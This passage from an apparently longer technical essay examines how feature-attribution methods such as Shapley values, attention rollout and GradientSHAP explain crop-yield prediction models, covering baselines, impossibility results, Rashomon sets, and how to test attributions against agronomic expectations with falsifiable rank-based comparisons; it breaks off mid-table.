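In the maize example, greenness gets more than twice as much credit as rain, but some of the greenness probably came from the rain. If average July rain would have left the canopy at average greenness, rain was responsible for the whole 1.6 t/ha. The Shapley calculation changes rain while holding greenness fixed, so some of the credit for rain goes to greenness, which is a symptom of it. The scores still describe the model correctly, and the model may be sound, but an agronomist who expected July rain to matter most would see a mismatch.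 Adding satellite images to a model adds more symptoms that share the credit for a drought.

The calculation also depends on predictions for fields that may not exist. The 7.4 in the table is the prediction for a very green crop after only average rain. If the training data contained few such fields, that number is largely a guess. If the model had predicted 6.6 instead, rain would be credited with 0.9 and greenness with 0.7. Their ranking would reverse, although the prediction for the real field would be the same.

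One remedy is to fill in missing values from similar fields rather than from the overall average. This avoids unrealistic combinations but can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose a model uses only greenness and predicts 7.6 t/ha for this field. Suppose also that fields with this much July rain, which tend to be greener than average, have a mean prediction of 7.0. Rain then adds 1.0 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so rain scores 0.5 and greenness 1.1. The earlier model, which did use rain, had the same scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite two earlier papers that found large scores for completely irrelevant features with this version of Shapley values.

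The baseline can change the sign of a score. For example, a model that has learned the inverted U of maize yield against March to August rain might predict 9.0 t/ha at 300 mm, 9.6 at 470 mm, 10.0 at 635 mm and 9.6 at 800 mm, with everything else fixed. For a field that received 800 mm, the score for rain is then +0.6 with a baseline of 300 mm, zero with 470 mm and −0.4 with 635 mm. All three scores are correct, but they seem to show, respectively, that rain increased yield, had no effect or reduced it. A benchmark therefore has to specify a baseline, such as "compared with a normal season in this county", as well as the expected sign.

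### Infidelity and sensitivity

Two common checks compare an explanation with the model instead of with crop science. Infidelity measures how well the scores predict what the model does when its inputs change:

infidelity = average of (change implied by the scores − actual change in the prediction)²

If the scores imply that 10 mm less rain lowers the prediction by 0.05 t/ha and the prediction actually falls by 0.15 t/ha, the squared error is 0.01. The analyst averages this error over many random changes to the inputs. Sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the inputs change very slightly. Two nearly identical pixels should normally have nearly identical explanations. Lower values are better for both the average error and sensitivity.

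An explanation can easily pass either check without describing the model. One that gives every field the same scores has a sensitivity of zero, whatever the model computes. If the random changes are tiny, both terms in the infidelity formula are close to zero, so almost any set of scores gets a low infidelity. Random scores are a useful comparison, as the random band order was in the crop-type experiment by Tahiliani and colleagues. An accurate explanation can also have a high sensitivity if the model has learned a real threshold, such as 29 °C for maize.

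### One model, two accounts of its inputs

Najjar, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Explainability of Multimodal Learning for Crop Yield Prediction*, applied both checks to a transformer that predicts harvester-mapped yield for each 10-metre pixel. Separate encoders process Sentinel-2 images, daily temperature and rain, soil properties and terrain, and a final linear layer combines their outputs. The main analysis used about a million pixels from 147 corn fields in Argentina. The team held out whole fields for testing, but the training data included every year. The best transformer reached an R² of 0.52 for pixels and 0.78 for field averages. The team explained a simpler version, with a pixel R² of 0.48, because it has only one attention matrix per layer.

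They compared attention rollout, generic attention (a variant that also uses gradients) and Shapley sampling, which had done well in an earlier comparison of eight methods on soybean. Infidelity was low for all three methods, so it did not help choose between them. Generic attention had the highest sensitivity on corn. Rollout was the most stable for every crop tested except Argentine soybean.

The team prefer rollout because it is fast and uses the network's own weights, which they believe makes it more faithful. But weights from inside a network do not necessarily determine its output, and one of their own results gives some reason for doubt. They compared pairs of pixels within 20 fields and found that pixels with similar predictions did not tend to have similar attention weights (the average correlation was about zero). Attention may show which dates the network uses without showing why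 one pixel gets a higher prediction than another in the same field.

The methods' results differed most when the team estimated how much each kind of input contributed. For one estimate, they added up the absolute Shapley values of all the features in each group. For the other, which they call weighted modality activation, they split the sum in the final layer into the parts that came from each encoder. The table shows the averages for the same 50 corn fields.

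| Input | Shapley sampling | Weighted modality activation |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 89.5% | 29.4% |
| Weather | 7.9% | 14.2% |
| Soil | under 2% | 41.3% |
| Terrain | under 1% | 15.1% |

Najjar and colleagues point out that weighted modality activation uses only the last layer, while Shapley sampling runs the entire network. The two methods may also measure different things because their baselines differ. Suppose the soil encoder adds 4 t/ha to every prediction, and the satellite encoder adds 3 t/ha in a good field and 1 t/ha in a poor one. Soil is then the most important input by share of the sum. But replacing a field's soil data with the average changes nothing, so soil's Shapley value is zero and satellite data accounts for the entire difference between the fields.

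Another of the team's results fits the Shapley ranking better. They trained simple linear models to reproduce the network's final prediction from each encoder's output, and the satellite encoder's output gave the most accurate results. But this test was likely to agree with the Shapley values because both concern differences between predictions. The team conclude that the conflict prevented them from drawing useful insights about the four inputs.

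Crop science cannot resolve the conflict either. An agronomist could accept a soil share of 41%, because soil clearly affects yield. A satellite share of 89.5% is also reasonable for a model that estimates yield from the canopy. Someone shown only one column of the table, whichever it was, would probably find it plausible.

### Reading the scores against soybean growth and weather

Najjar and colleagues also compared attributions with growth stages in three Argentine soybean fields, using approximate stage dates from a commercial crop model. Satellite images had little importance while the plants emerged and grew leaves. Their importance rose slightly during flowering and pod formation, and in two of the three fields it peaked during seed filling. This roughly fits the critical period from R3 to R6.

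The weather scores did not fit crop science. Across 50 more soybean fields, weather affected the model's predictions most early in the season and shortly before harvest. It had little effect while pods and seeds formed, which is when stress reduces yield most, according to a growers' guide that the team cite. The team suggest that the early peak reflects how temperature and moisture affect the speed at which seedlings emerge, and that the late peak reflects the beans' need for suitable weather to dry before harvest. But they note that stress at maturity has almost no effect on yield. They acknowledge that the model seems to have missed important patterns and call for checks with agronomists.

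The mismatch could be harmless, because images from the seed-filling stage already show much of the weather's effect on the canopy. The explanation may therefore attribute that effect to the images, as happened with greenness in the maize example. More worryingly, the network may use weather to identify places and years. The weather data came from a grid of about 30 km, so all pixels in a field had the same values, and a few distinctive days could identify a farm and season.

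To find out whether the network's attention depended on particular weather events, the team trained small decision trees to predict each day's rollout score from its temperature, rainfall and number of days before harvest. For one farm with two corn fields in 2023, a tree reached an R² of 0.75 on its test data but used only the number of days before harvest, not temperature or rainfall. Days 207 to 213 before harvest had a score of 0.017, compared with 0.004 to 0.006 for the rest of the season.

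A deeper tree for another farm did use temperature. The scores were highest more than 198 days before harvest, on days with a mean below about 26 °C and a minimum above about 17 °C. The team infer from this that temperature may play a critical role early in the season. However, with three neighbouring fields and a single year, it is hard to separate the effect of warm nights from the effect of the dates when they occurred.

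The trees' test scores are also weaker evidence than they look. For the farm with two fields, the training set had 70,400 rows, which implies 88,000 in total, or about 220 days for each of 400 pixels. Every pixel in a field had the same weather and weather attributions, so the data contained only about 440 different rows, one per field per day. The team shuffled the rows before splitting them, so nearly every test row had an exact copy in the training set.

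A separate experiment supports the suspicion about years. When the team retrained the network on corn with one year left out at a time, R² for field averages was negative in four of six years. This result is only suggestive, because they had not tuned the network for this task and some years had fewer than ten fields. Still, even a faithful explanation of this network might describe patterns that hold only in the years it was trained on.

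### When scores do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues asked what anyone can infer about a model from its attributions. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose an agronomist wants to know whether slightly more July rain would raise or lower the prediction for a field, and decides by looking at the score for rain. For sufficiently flexible models, such as most neural networks, the theorem gives a limit on the worst-case results:

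rate of correct answers for rising models + rate of correct answers for falling models ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the score is guaranteed to do better.

The proof relies on baseline fields whose rainfall differs from that of the field being explained. Suppose that field had 100 mm of July rain, and a model's predictions rise as rain increases from 90 to 110 mm. Some of the baseline fields lie outside that range, where a flexible model can make almost any prediction, so one can adjust its predictions there until the score for rain is +0.5. One can do the same with a model whose predictions fall from 90 to 110 mm. Both models then have the same score, although they respond to rain in opposite ways in that range.

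The theorem covers every model that a flexible network could represent, including many that training on real data would never produce. To see whether the problem occurs in practice, the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, none about crops. SHAP, the most widely used version of Shapley values, and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based only on the model's behavior near an example, such as its slope there, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images.

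Shapley values are still a valid way to divide up the difference from a baseline, but they are a poor guide to what happens when an input changes a little, and many agronomic expectations are about such small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead running the model many times with different inputs. To test the 29 °C threshold for maize, an analyst can raise the temperature from 25 to 35 °C in small steps and see where the predicted yield starts to fall.

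The number of runs depends on how many features change at once. The team give a formula for the chance of detecting that a model responds to a feature:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest response that matters, δ is the size of the change in the input, L is the steepest slope the model can have, and n is the number of runs. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten features changing together, the team estimated that a chance above 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs. Repeated runs do not solve the problem of correlated inputs, because a hotter July with an unchanged canopy may be unrealistic.

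### Spurious signals that nobody is looking for

An analyst who suspects that a model relies on elevation can test that directly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the analyst doesn't know what to suspect. They planted signals in training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all children before puberty. A network trained on these X-rays to estimate bone age learned to use the tag. To confirm this, they added the tag to other X-rays, and counted a network as relying on the tag only if its answer changed to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time.

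When an X-ray contained the tag, the attribution maps of a network that relied on the tag usually highlighted it. Four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the tag's location. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal networks, so a map could highlight the tag even when the network did not rely on it. On X-rays without the tag, the team judged that the maps gave no clear sign that a network relied on it. A blurred background is much less conspicuous than the tag, and even people who knew about it found it hard to detect.

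The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. The median rating for classifiers that relied on spurious signals was 4 out of 5 with no explanation and 3 with attribution maps. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject a faulty model, and telling participants about possible spurious signals did not lower the rating with maps. The median fell to 2 only when participants knew about the possible signals and were shown explanations from a method that tests for named concepts.

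In a yield model, elevation that identifies a farm is more like the blur in Adebayo and colleagues' images than the tag, because a high score for elevation does not look absurd. Modellers should therefore list suspected shortcuts in advance and test each one on fields where it is present. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and are unsure whether their results extend to time series, which most yield models use. In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common scale for comparing how well different types of explanation reveal unknown spurious signals, and argues that some may be effective.

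### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even a faithful explanation describes only one model, and another model might predict yield just as well in a different way. Lischeid, Webber and colleagues (*Machine learning in crop yield modelling*, 2021) encountered this problem when modelling 40 years of yields from 351 German counties. They first removed the gains from breeding and better management by subtracting a smooth trend fitted to the highest yields. They then searched a large set of weather and soil variables for the best predictors of silage maize, winter barley, winter rapeseed and winter wheat yields. Two types of model, random forests and support vector machines, explained 50% to 70% of the variation.

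Different sets of predictors performed equally well, so the team could not use accuracy to identify the most reliable model and concluded that the choice required expert judgement. That is reasonable, but if experts choose a model because its predictors make agronomic sense, they can't later cite this as independent support for the model.

Leo Breiman pointed out that when many models fit the data well, it is unclear which one to interpret. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, a term that *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) traces to him. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best yield model has an error of 0.60 t/ha and the margin is 5%, every model with an error of up to 0.63 t/ha belongs to the set. According to research reviewed in *VAR* (2025), noisy data make these sets large. Yield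 data are noisy, so many models with different attributions may be equally defensible. How researchers split the data for cross-validation can also change which features appear important.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Crop yield prediction via explainable AI and interpretable machine learning*, tested whether accurate models recover the true relationships in data. They compared seven methods on synthetic data, where they knew those relationships. Six, including neural networks and random forests, "predicted well but for wrong reasons". Only the team's own Bayesian ensemble, which averages many competing models, recovered the true relationships. On maize yields from Ohio, it was also the only method to detect two changes in the long-term trend, which the team link to the adoption of hybrid corn in the 1940s and slower technological progress in the 1970s.

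The team designed the winning method themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Their results also cast doubt on a step in the German study. Hu and colleagues argue that because climate and technology both shape long-term yields, removing the trend before analysing the weather causes a bias that later analysis cannot correct. They instead estimate the effects of climate and technology together.

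Correlated inputs make disagreement between models unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, one good model may rely more on hot days than on dry air, while an equally good one does the reverse. A faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so it is not stable. Keeping the ranking stable requires either misdescribing one of the models or leaving the two features unranked.

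For yield models, it may be better not to rank features such as hot days and dry air against each other. A benchmark could treat them as a single group and test only whether the model responds to the group as expected. Researchers can also report how much a feature's importance varies across the whole Rashomon set, as *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes. If shuffling July rain adds between 0.2 and 0.4 t/ha to the error of every good model, no model of that type predicts well without it. If the range runs from 0 to 0.4, some good models do not need July rain. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also repeats the analysis on resampled data, because the range can change from one sample to the next.

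Which models to explain depends on the purpose. An insurer needs to know what its own model relies on, and a faithful explanation of that model is still correct even if other models are equally accurate. A researcher who wants to learn what limits wheat yields needs to explain the whole set of equally accurate models, because a single model's attributions may reflect an arbitrary choice between interchangeable features.

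The same freedom makes it easy to find a plausible model by searching for one. Suppose an unsound model has a 10% chance of matching a demanding expectation. If a team trains ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anyone judging the match therefore needs to know how many models the team trained and whether it looked at the attributions before choosing one.

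## Comparing growth-stage importance with the agronomic literature

After computing attributions, the next step is to compare them with crop science. Najjar and colleagues did this in a 2024 study of soybean, wheat and rapeseed, published in a journal in 2025 as *Explainability of Subfield Level Crop Yield Prediction Using Remote Sensing*. They concluded that their models had "learned agronomically meaningful cues". Najjar's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Interpretable Machine Learning for Earth Observation*, describes the study at greater length. The team reported their method and intermediate results in enough detail for a reader to test the conclusion.

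### Four datasets and their accuracy

The 1,061 fields form four datasets: 190 soybean fields in Argentina, 572 soybean fields in Uruguay, and 111 rapeseed and 188 wheat fields in Germany. All the German fields belong to the same six farms. For each dataset, the team trained one version of the network on every usable Sentinel-2 image from sowing to harvest, one on monthly values, and one on monthly values plus weather, soil and terrain. They also tried replacing the raw bands with vegetation indices, which agronomists find easier to interpret. The table gives R² for field averages, then for single pixels.

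| Dataset | All images | Monthly | Monthly plus weather, soil and terrain | All images, vegetation indices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean, Argentina | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Soybean, Uruguay | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.76 / 0.41 | 0.77 / 0.41 |
| Rapeseed, Germany | 0.67 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.31 |
| Wheat, Germany | 0.55 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.33 | 0.11 / 0.07 |

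The wheat models are the weakest. They explain only about a third of the variation between pixels, so we would learn little about how wheat yield forms from even an accurate account of what they use. The team suggests that the inputs may lack information that matters for wheat, and that clouds and the quality of the harvest records may also contribute.

R² for wheat fields fell from 0.55 to 0.11 when vegetation indices replaced the raw bands. Najjar and colleagues link this drop to the attributions, which showed that the third red-edge band and one of the shortwave infrared bands were important in the raw-band models for wheat. None of the chosen indices used either band. They also suggest that indices capture only simple combinations of bands, while a network can learn more complex ones.

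The first explanation assumes that a band with a high score is hard to replace, but an experiment by Tahiliani and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They ranked ten bands for their crop-type network, then trained new networks on only the top five or only the bottom five. The bottom five did as well or better. They repeated the experiment with the ranking from a second, equally accurate run of the same code, in which only two bands had swapped places, and the top five did better. A likely reason is that the bands carry much of the same information. By the team's measure, any five carry only about as much information as 1.4 to 2.6 independent signals. For wheat yield, a direct test would be to add the two missing bands to the indices and see whether accuracy recovers.

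### From eight methods to one score per stage

Najjar and colleagues first compared eight attribution methods, including Shapley sampling, occlusion, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, on the monthly model for Argentine soybean. The methods differed in which bands they ranked as important, but they all gave little importance to the months before sowing and after harvest, and the most to the last part of the season.

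Part of this agreement follows from how the team prepared the data. They set both the input and the baseline to −1 in months outside the growing season, so any method that compares the two has to score those months at zero.

Shapley sampling was the only method with low values for both infidelity and sensitivity. It also gave the smoothest maps, with similar scores for neighbouring pixels. The team used it from then on.

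They also had to choose between a padded baseline, which is −1 everywhere, as if the field had no data, and a mean baseline, which is the average of each input across the dataset. With the mean baseline, scores tended to be positive in the high-yielding parts of a field and negative in the low-yielding parts. With the padded baseline, all the scores on a map had the same sign. The team chose the mean baseline, which is sensible for explaining why one spot yields more than average. But the scores' resemblance to the yield map is weak evidence that they are right. Because Shapley values are complete, they have to be mostly positive, or include some large positive values, wherever the model predicts a high yield.

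To get from these scores to growth stages, the team converted each one into a share of the pixel's total:

share of input j = |aⱼ| / (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

importance of a stage = sum of the shares of all inputs dated within that stage

Suppose a pixel has only four inputs, with scores of +0.6, −0.2, +0.4 and −0.8 t/ha. Their absolute values add up to 2.0, so their shares are 30%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If the first two inputs date from flowering, flowering has an importance of 40%. The team averaged each stage's importance over pixels and fields, and took approximate stage dates from a commercial crop model.

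Taking absolute values discards the sign, so stage importance, like a rollout score, shows when a model uses the images but not whether they raise or lower the prediction. The division also gives every pixel equal weight, whether its scores are +0.01 and −0.01 t/ha or +1 and −1 t/ha. A long stage usually contains more images than a short one, so its sum has more terms.

### The reasons given for each crop

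The team then looked in the agronomic literature for reasons why the stages with high importance might matter.

| Crop | Stage with high importance | Reason the team give |
|---|---|---|
| Soybean | Leaf growth | Nodes and branches form, and a poor canopy shows by the end of the stage |
| Soybean | First pods | Good conditions lead to more pods, more beans per pod and larger seeds |
| Soybean | Full pod to full seed | Seeds fill, and stress reduces yield most |
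| Soybean, Argentina only | Full maturity | Ripe pods change colour and become easier to see |
| Rapeseed | Leaf development to heading | Growth before flowering supports the number of pods |
| Rapeseed | Flowering | It is the most decisive stage for yield, and the flowers change the reflected light |
| Rapeseed | Pod filling | Yield rises with the light the crop intercepts |
| Wheat | Tillering | The canopy forms |
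| Wheat | Shoot development | The canopy becomes denser and easier to see |
| Wheat | Heading and flowering | Pollination determines the number of grains |
| Wheat | Ripening | The green fades, which satellites can detect |

Most of these statements about crops are reasonable, but some explain why a stage affects yield and others explain why yield is visible at that stage. An author who accepts either as a match can defend almost any stage. For example, stress at full maturity in soybean has almost no effect on yield, as the group noted in their later transformer study, yet the importance of that stage counts as a match here because the pods are visible.

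Tillering in wheat could just as well have counted as a mismatch. The team cite its great agronomic importance, but they also note that many tillers never produce a spike, and the grazing trial described by Slafer and colleagues showed that wheat can lose canopy early without losing yield. The team's explanation for flowering, that the wheat model uses the blossoms, is also doubtful because wheat flowers are tiny and unlikely to be visible in a 10-metre pixel.

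The team discussed the stages with high importance but did not check in the same way whether a critical stage had too little. They reported such a case a year later, in the transformer study of soybean.

### Stage length, soil maps and a neighbouring country

Najjar and colleagues counted the satellite images in each growth stage because stage length might explain part of the pattern. In soybean, importance broadly followed the image count, with both high in the long leaf-growth stage and low in the short late stages. The early stages of rapeseed showed a similar pattern, but its late stages were important despite being short. The link was weaker in wheat, where shoot and fruit development were the most important stages but not the longest.

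The team replied that stage length influences importance but is not the only factor, so it is reasonable to assume that the models had captured some crop biology. Length does seem not to be the only factor for wheat and late rapeseed, but it does not follow that the models captured crop biology, because other things could also make importance depart from stage length. Some stages are cloudier than others, and some show more contrast between fields. The network may also give more weight to late images, because it computes the yield from its state after the last one. Wheat, the crop whose importance pattern depends least on stage length, is also the crop whose yield the models predict worst.

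Soil raises a similar question. When the team added weather, soil and terrain data, satellite data accounted for nearly half of the total importance in Argentina, about 40% in Uruguay and only about 25% in Germany. Soil accounted for most of the rest, and in Germany it was far more important than the satellite data. The team treat soil's importance as real, and they cite a study of how topography affects wheat to support the role of terrain in Germany.

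The number of inputs of each type may be a simpler explanation. Each month had 12 satellite bands, 4 weather variables and 5 terrain variables. The soil data covered eight properties at three depths, which makes 24 inputs if the network received each depth separately. Giving all 45 inputs equal weight would then produce a satellite share of 27% (12/45) and a soil share of 53% (24/45). The German result is close to these shares. Soil maps may also help a network recognise individual fields.

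The soil share also depended on the network. In the group's transformer study, Shapley sampling gave satellite images the dominant share for corn and, according to Najjar, for the other crops and regions too. The two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, because the first replaced one value at a time and the second replaced a whole date at a time. But an agronomist who had accepted the first study's high soil share as a sign of sound reasoning would have had to accept nearly the opposite result a year later.

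The team's testing and model selection also limit what the match can show. Because they split the data only by field, a network could score well by recognising a farm or year from its training data. For each dataset they explained only the fold with the highest R², reasoning that more accurate models give more informative explanations. Attributions from the other nine networks per dataset and training version would have shown whether the stages' order of importance was stable, without any new data.

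The comparison between Argentina and Uruguay came closest to testing a prediction that could fail. The team expected similar attributions because the crop was the same and the regions were close together. They plotted the attributions for 10,000 pixels from each country in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few. With all images, the two countries formed clearly separate groups. The attributions overlapped more with monthly data and after the team summed them by growth stage.

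The team also explained this, noting that the satellite data differed between the countries and that dates did not line up across fields. Flowering was notably more influential in one country than in the other, which they attributed to possible differences in farming practice, such as fertiliser and herbicide use. Any of these explanations may be right, and two separately trained networks can differ even on identical data. Still, the different patterns did not count against the models, although similar ones would have counted in their favour.

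### Using attributions to flag bad fields

For the Argentine soybean model with monthly data, the team also compared the importance of growth stages in each field with the average across all the explained fields, rather than with the agronomic literature. Fields further from the average pattern tended to have a lower R² (correlation −0.48, p = 0.003). This could be useful because a forecaster can compute attributions before harvest, when there are no yields to check the predictions against.

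The relationship is too weak to judge a single field by. A correlation of −0.48 means distance accounts for about 23% of the variation in R². The reported p-values imply about 35 fields, and with so few the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to −0.70. The result also depends on the method. Without grouping by stage, the correlation was −0.32 and not statistically significant at the 5% level. For the network trained on all images, it was −0.37 with grouping and −0.17 without.

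The team also compared each field with the average of the best-predicted fields instead of all fields. Those tests are partly circular, because the fields that make up this average have a high R² and are bound to be fairly close to the average. Splitting 190 fields into ten folds leaves about 19 for testing each network. If one network was used to explain all 35 fields, it had trained on many of them, and for those R² measures fit rather than prediction. A field can also have a low R² simply because it is uniform, since the same errors lower R² more when there is little variation to explain.

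Even a stronger correlation would not show that the average pattern is agronomically right. If a network relied on the wrong stage in nearly every field, the average pattern would be wrong too, and the method would flag the few fields where the network departed from it.

### Reasons found after the result

The problem with comparing a model's explanations to the literature has a long history in neural network research. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and too seldom states hypotheses that a result could prove wrong. Many studies have no null hypothesis, meaning they don't state what the result would look like if the idea were false.

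Leavitt and Morcos's main example concerns attribution maps for photographs. In work they review, researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained the network on shuffled labels, and many attribution methods still produced nearly the same maps. In many cases, a simple edge-tracing program that used no network gave similar maps too. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right whether or not they described the network. In Leavitt and Morcos's words, they gave "the answer we wanted to hear". A mid-season peak in importance may likewise look right to yield modellers whether or not it describes their model.

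They also warn about "researcher degrees of freedom", the many choices researchers make while analysing data. With eight attribution methods, two baselines, three sets of inputs and ten folds, Najjar and colleagues could have produced 480 explanations for each dataset. They based most of their choices on stability or accuracy and described them openly, and nothing suggests that they searched for the best match. But they had no similar criterion for deciding which facts about a crop would count as a match.

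Najjar's thesis likewise criticises researchers who pick out plausible-looking examples or treat importance scores as causes, and it recommends quantitative evaluation instead. The 2024 study followed this advice when it used infidelity and sensitivity to compare attribution methods, but its comparison with agronomy was still only in words.

Other yield studies make the same kind of argument. *UniCrop* (2026) describes a rice model whose predictions rose with humidity and stable night temperatures and fell with extreme heat, and concludes that its inputs capture real drivers "rather than spurious correlations". Unlike the growth-stage shares, these scores show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. But if the best-managed rice farms were in humid areas, humidity would get the same positive score. For canola, *FARM* (2025) reports that a network's attention was highest in July,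 and states that this "aligns perfectly with established crop physiology" because the crop flowers and sets pods then. A network that only measured how green the fields were in midsummer might give the same result.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adopts the demand for falsifiable claims and calls for clear criteria for success or failure. Leavitt and Morcos show how to make such claims by improving a hypothesis about single neurons in four steps. The table applies the same steps to a wheat yield model.

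| Strength | Hypothesis | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The model uses agronomically meaningful cues | None, because nearly any cue can be given a meaning |
| Weak | Stages that matter for yield have high importance | Almost none, because most stages matter in some way |
| Average | Without images from around flowering, the model's error increases | The error stays the same |
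| Strong | Removing images from between stem elongation and flowering increases the error more than removing equally many from tillering; if only the number of images matters, the increases are equal | The increases are equal, or tillering matters more |

The best test of the strong version would be to retrain the model without the images. Blanking out the images in a trained model is quicker, but part of the error may come from the unfamiliar input.

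### A comparison that can fail

Attributions can also be put to a stricter test without any retraining. Before computing them, the analyst ranks the growth stages by how important they should be. Spearman's rank correlation then measures how well the model's ranking agrees:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

With n = 5 stages, Spearman's ρ is 1 − (sum of squared rank differences)/20. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If two stages with adjacent ranks swap places, each is off by one rank, so the sum is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

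Five growth stages can be ranked in 120 orders. Only the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 with the reference order, so a random order passes 4.2% of the time. In a verbal comparison where every stage has a reason to be important, all 120 orders could pass.

Suppose a sound model passes the strict test only half the time, because the benchmark is imperfect. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.5/0.042, or about 12, which raises a probability of 50% to 92%. A verbal match that every model achieves leaves the probability at 50%. The 4.2% chance of a random pass applies to a single attempt, and the chance of at least one random pass over four independent datasets is about 16%.

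Rank correlation is also stricter than cosine similarity. Najjar and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare growth-stage patterns between training versions and found values from 0.91 to 1.00. Importance shares are never negative, which alone keeps cosine similarity high. If one model's shares are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% and another's are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, their cosine similarity is 0.78, although their rankings are exactly opposite.

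### A null model based on stage length

The 4.2% figure assumes that an unsound model ranks the stages at random. Its ranking may instead follow stage length, as importance largely did in soybean. A simple null model therefore gives each stage a share of importance equal to its share of the images. In the invented wheat example below, the season has 40 images, and agronomists have ranked the stages by how much a week of stress would harm yield.

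| Stage | Expected rank | Images | Share of images | Share of importance | Importance ÷ image share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowering | 1 | 2 | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Heading | 2 | 6 | 15% | 17% | 1.1 |
| Stem elongation | 3 | 10 | 25% | 31% | 1.2 |
| Grain filling | 4 | 8 | 20% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Tillering | 5 | 14 | 35% | 26% | 0.7 |

Stem elongation ranks first by total importance and flowering ranks last. This ranking has a correlation of −0.5 with the agronomists' ranking and 0.8 with the number of images, so the model seems to reflect little besides stage length. The last column shows total importance divided by the null model's prediction. By this measure, flowering ranks first, only heading and stem elongation differ from their positions in the agronomists' ranking, and the correlation with that ranking rises to 0.9.

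Differences in stage length hid a match here, but they can also produce a misleading one. If the agronomists had ranked the longest stages highest, a model whose importance followed the number of images would have scored a perfect 1. It therefore helps to compare the benchmark ranking with stage length first. If the two rankings are nearly the same, total importance cannot distinguish a sound model from the null model.

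Dividing by the number of images can also overcorrect. The 14 tillering images may be so similar that a model needs only one of them. Shapley values would then divide the credit among all 14, making each look unimportant. The ratio for flowering is based on only two images, so one cloudy day could change it a lot. Computing both rankings and reporting the better one raises the probability of passing by chance to as much as 8.3%.

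A more thorough null model would copy the check that Leavitt and Morcos describe for photographs. The analyst gives each field the harvest of another field, retrains the network and recomputes each stage's importance. The analyst should exchange harvests between whole fields rather than pixels, because pixels in the same field are so alike. Many repetitions show how much importance each stage gets from the number of images, cloud gaps and the network's design alone. If flowering gets between 4% and 8% in 100 such networks and 10% in the real one, image counts are unlikely to explain the difference. But the real network may still have used the flowering images to recognise which farm a field belonged to.

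## Asking agronomists to commit themselves before they see the model

Najjar and colleagues looked for agronomic reasons only after they knew which growth stages had scored highest. In an earlier study, *Interpretability of deep learning models for crop yield forecasting* (2023), Paudel, de Wit and colleagues asked five experts how each input should affect yield before training any neural networks. Four of the five later judged what the networks had learned.

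### The survey and the models

The data came from the system that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) uses to forecast harvests. The team modelled soft wheat and grain maize in five countries, but the experts judged only the French models, because France has good records and its yields vary a lot. Each training example was the average yield of one region in one year.

The experts scored each seasonal input separately for six periods, from before emergence to maturity. The scale ran from −1 (strong negative influence on yield) through 0 (none) to +1 (strong positive influence). Inputs that do not change during the season, such as elevation, needed only one score.

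The networks were the same type that Najjar and colleagues used. They received ten seasonal inputs for every ten-day period up to 60 days before harvest. These included temperature, rain and a satellite measure of how much usable sunlight the canopy absorbs. Others, such as biomass, leaf area and soil moisture, came from WOFOST, a process-based crop model. The networks also received static data on soil, terrain, field size and irrigation, as well as yields from the previous five years, which show the trend.

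For each crop, the team trained ten networks, ran GradientSHAP ten times on each and added up the scores. They chose GradientSHAP because its scores varied least between runs. For wheat, integrated gradients, a closely related method, gave nearly the same scores as GradientSHAP (a distance of 0.005), while occlusion gave quite different ones (0.215). The experts judged only the GradientSHAP scores.

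The agronomists stated whether they agreed with the direction of each input's effect and its size relative to the effects of other inputs. They could also say they did not understand the relationship. Afterwards they discussed the results together.

### Wheat made more sense than maize

The yield trend had the highest importance for both crops, static inputs generally came second, and seasonal inputs had little importance. Most of the experts agreed with this order, since the trend and the region set the general level of yield and the weather causes smaller changes around it. But a model could easily meet this expectation without learning anything about crop growth, by relying on the last five harvests.

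The table compares the experts' expectations with the networks' scores for the more specific inputs.

| Input | Expected effect | French wheat | French maize |
|---|---|---|---|
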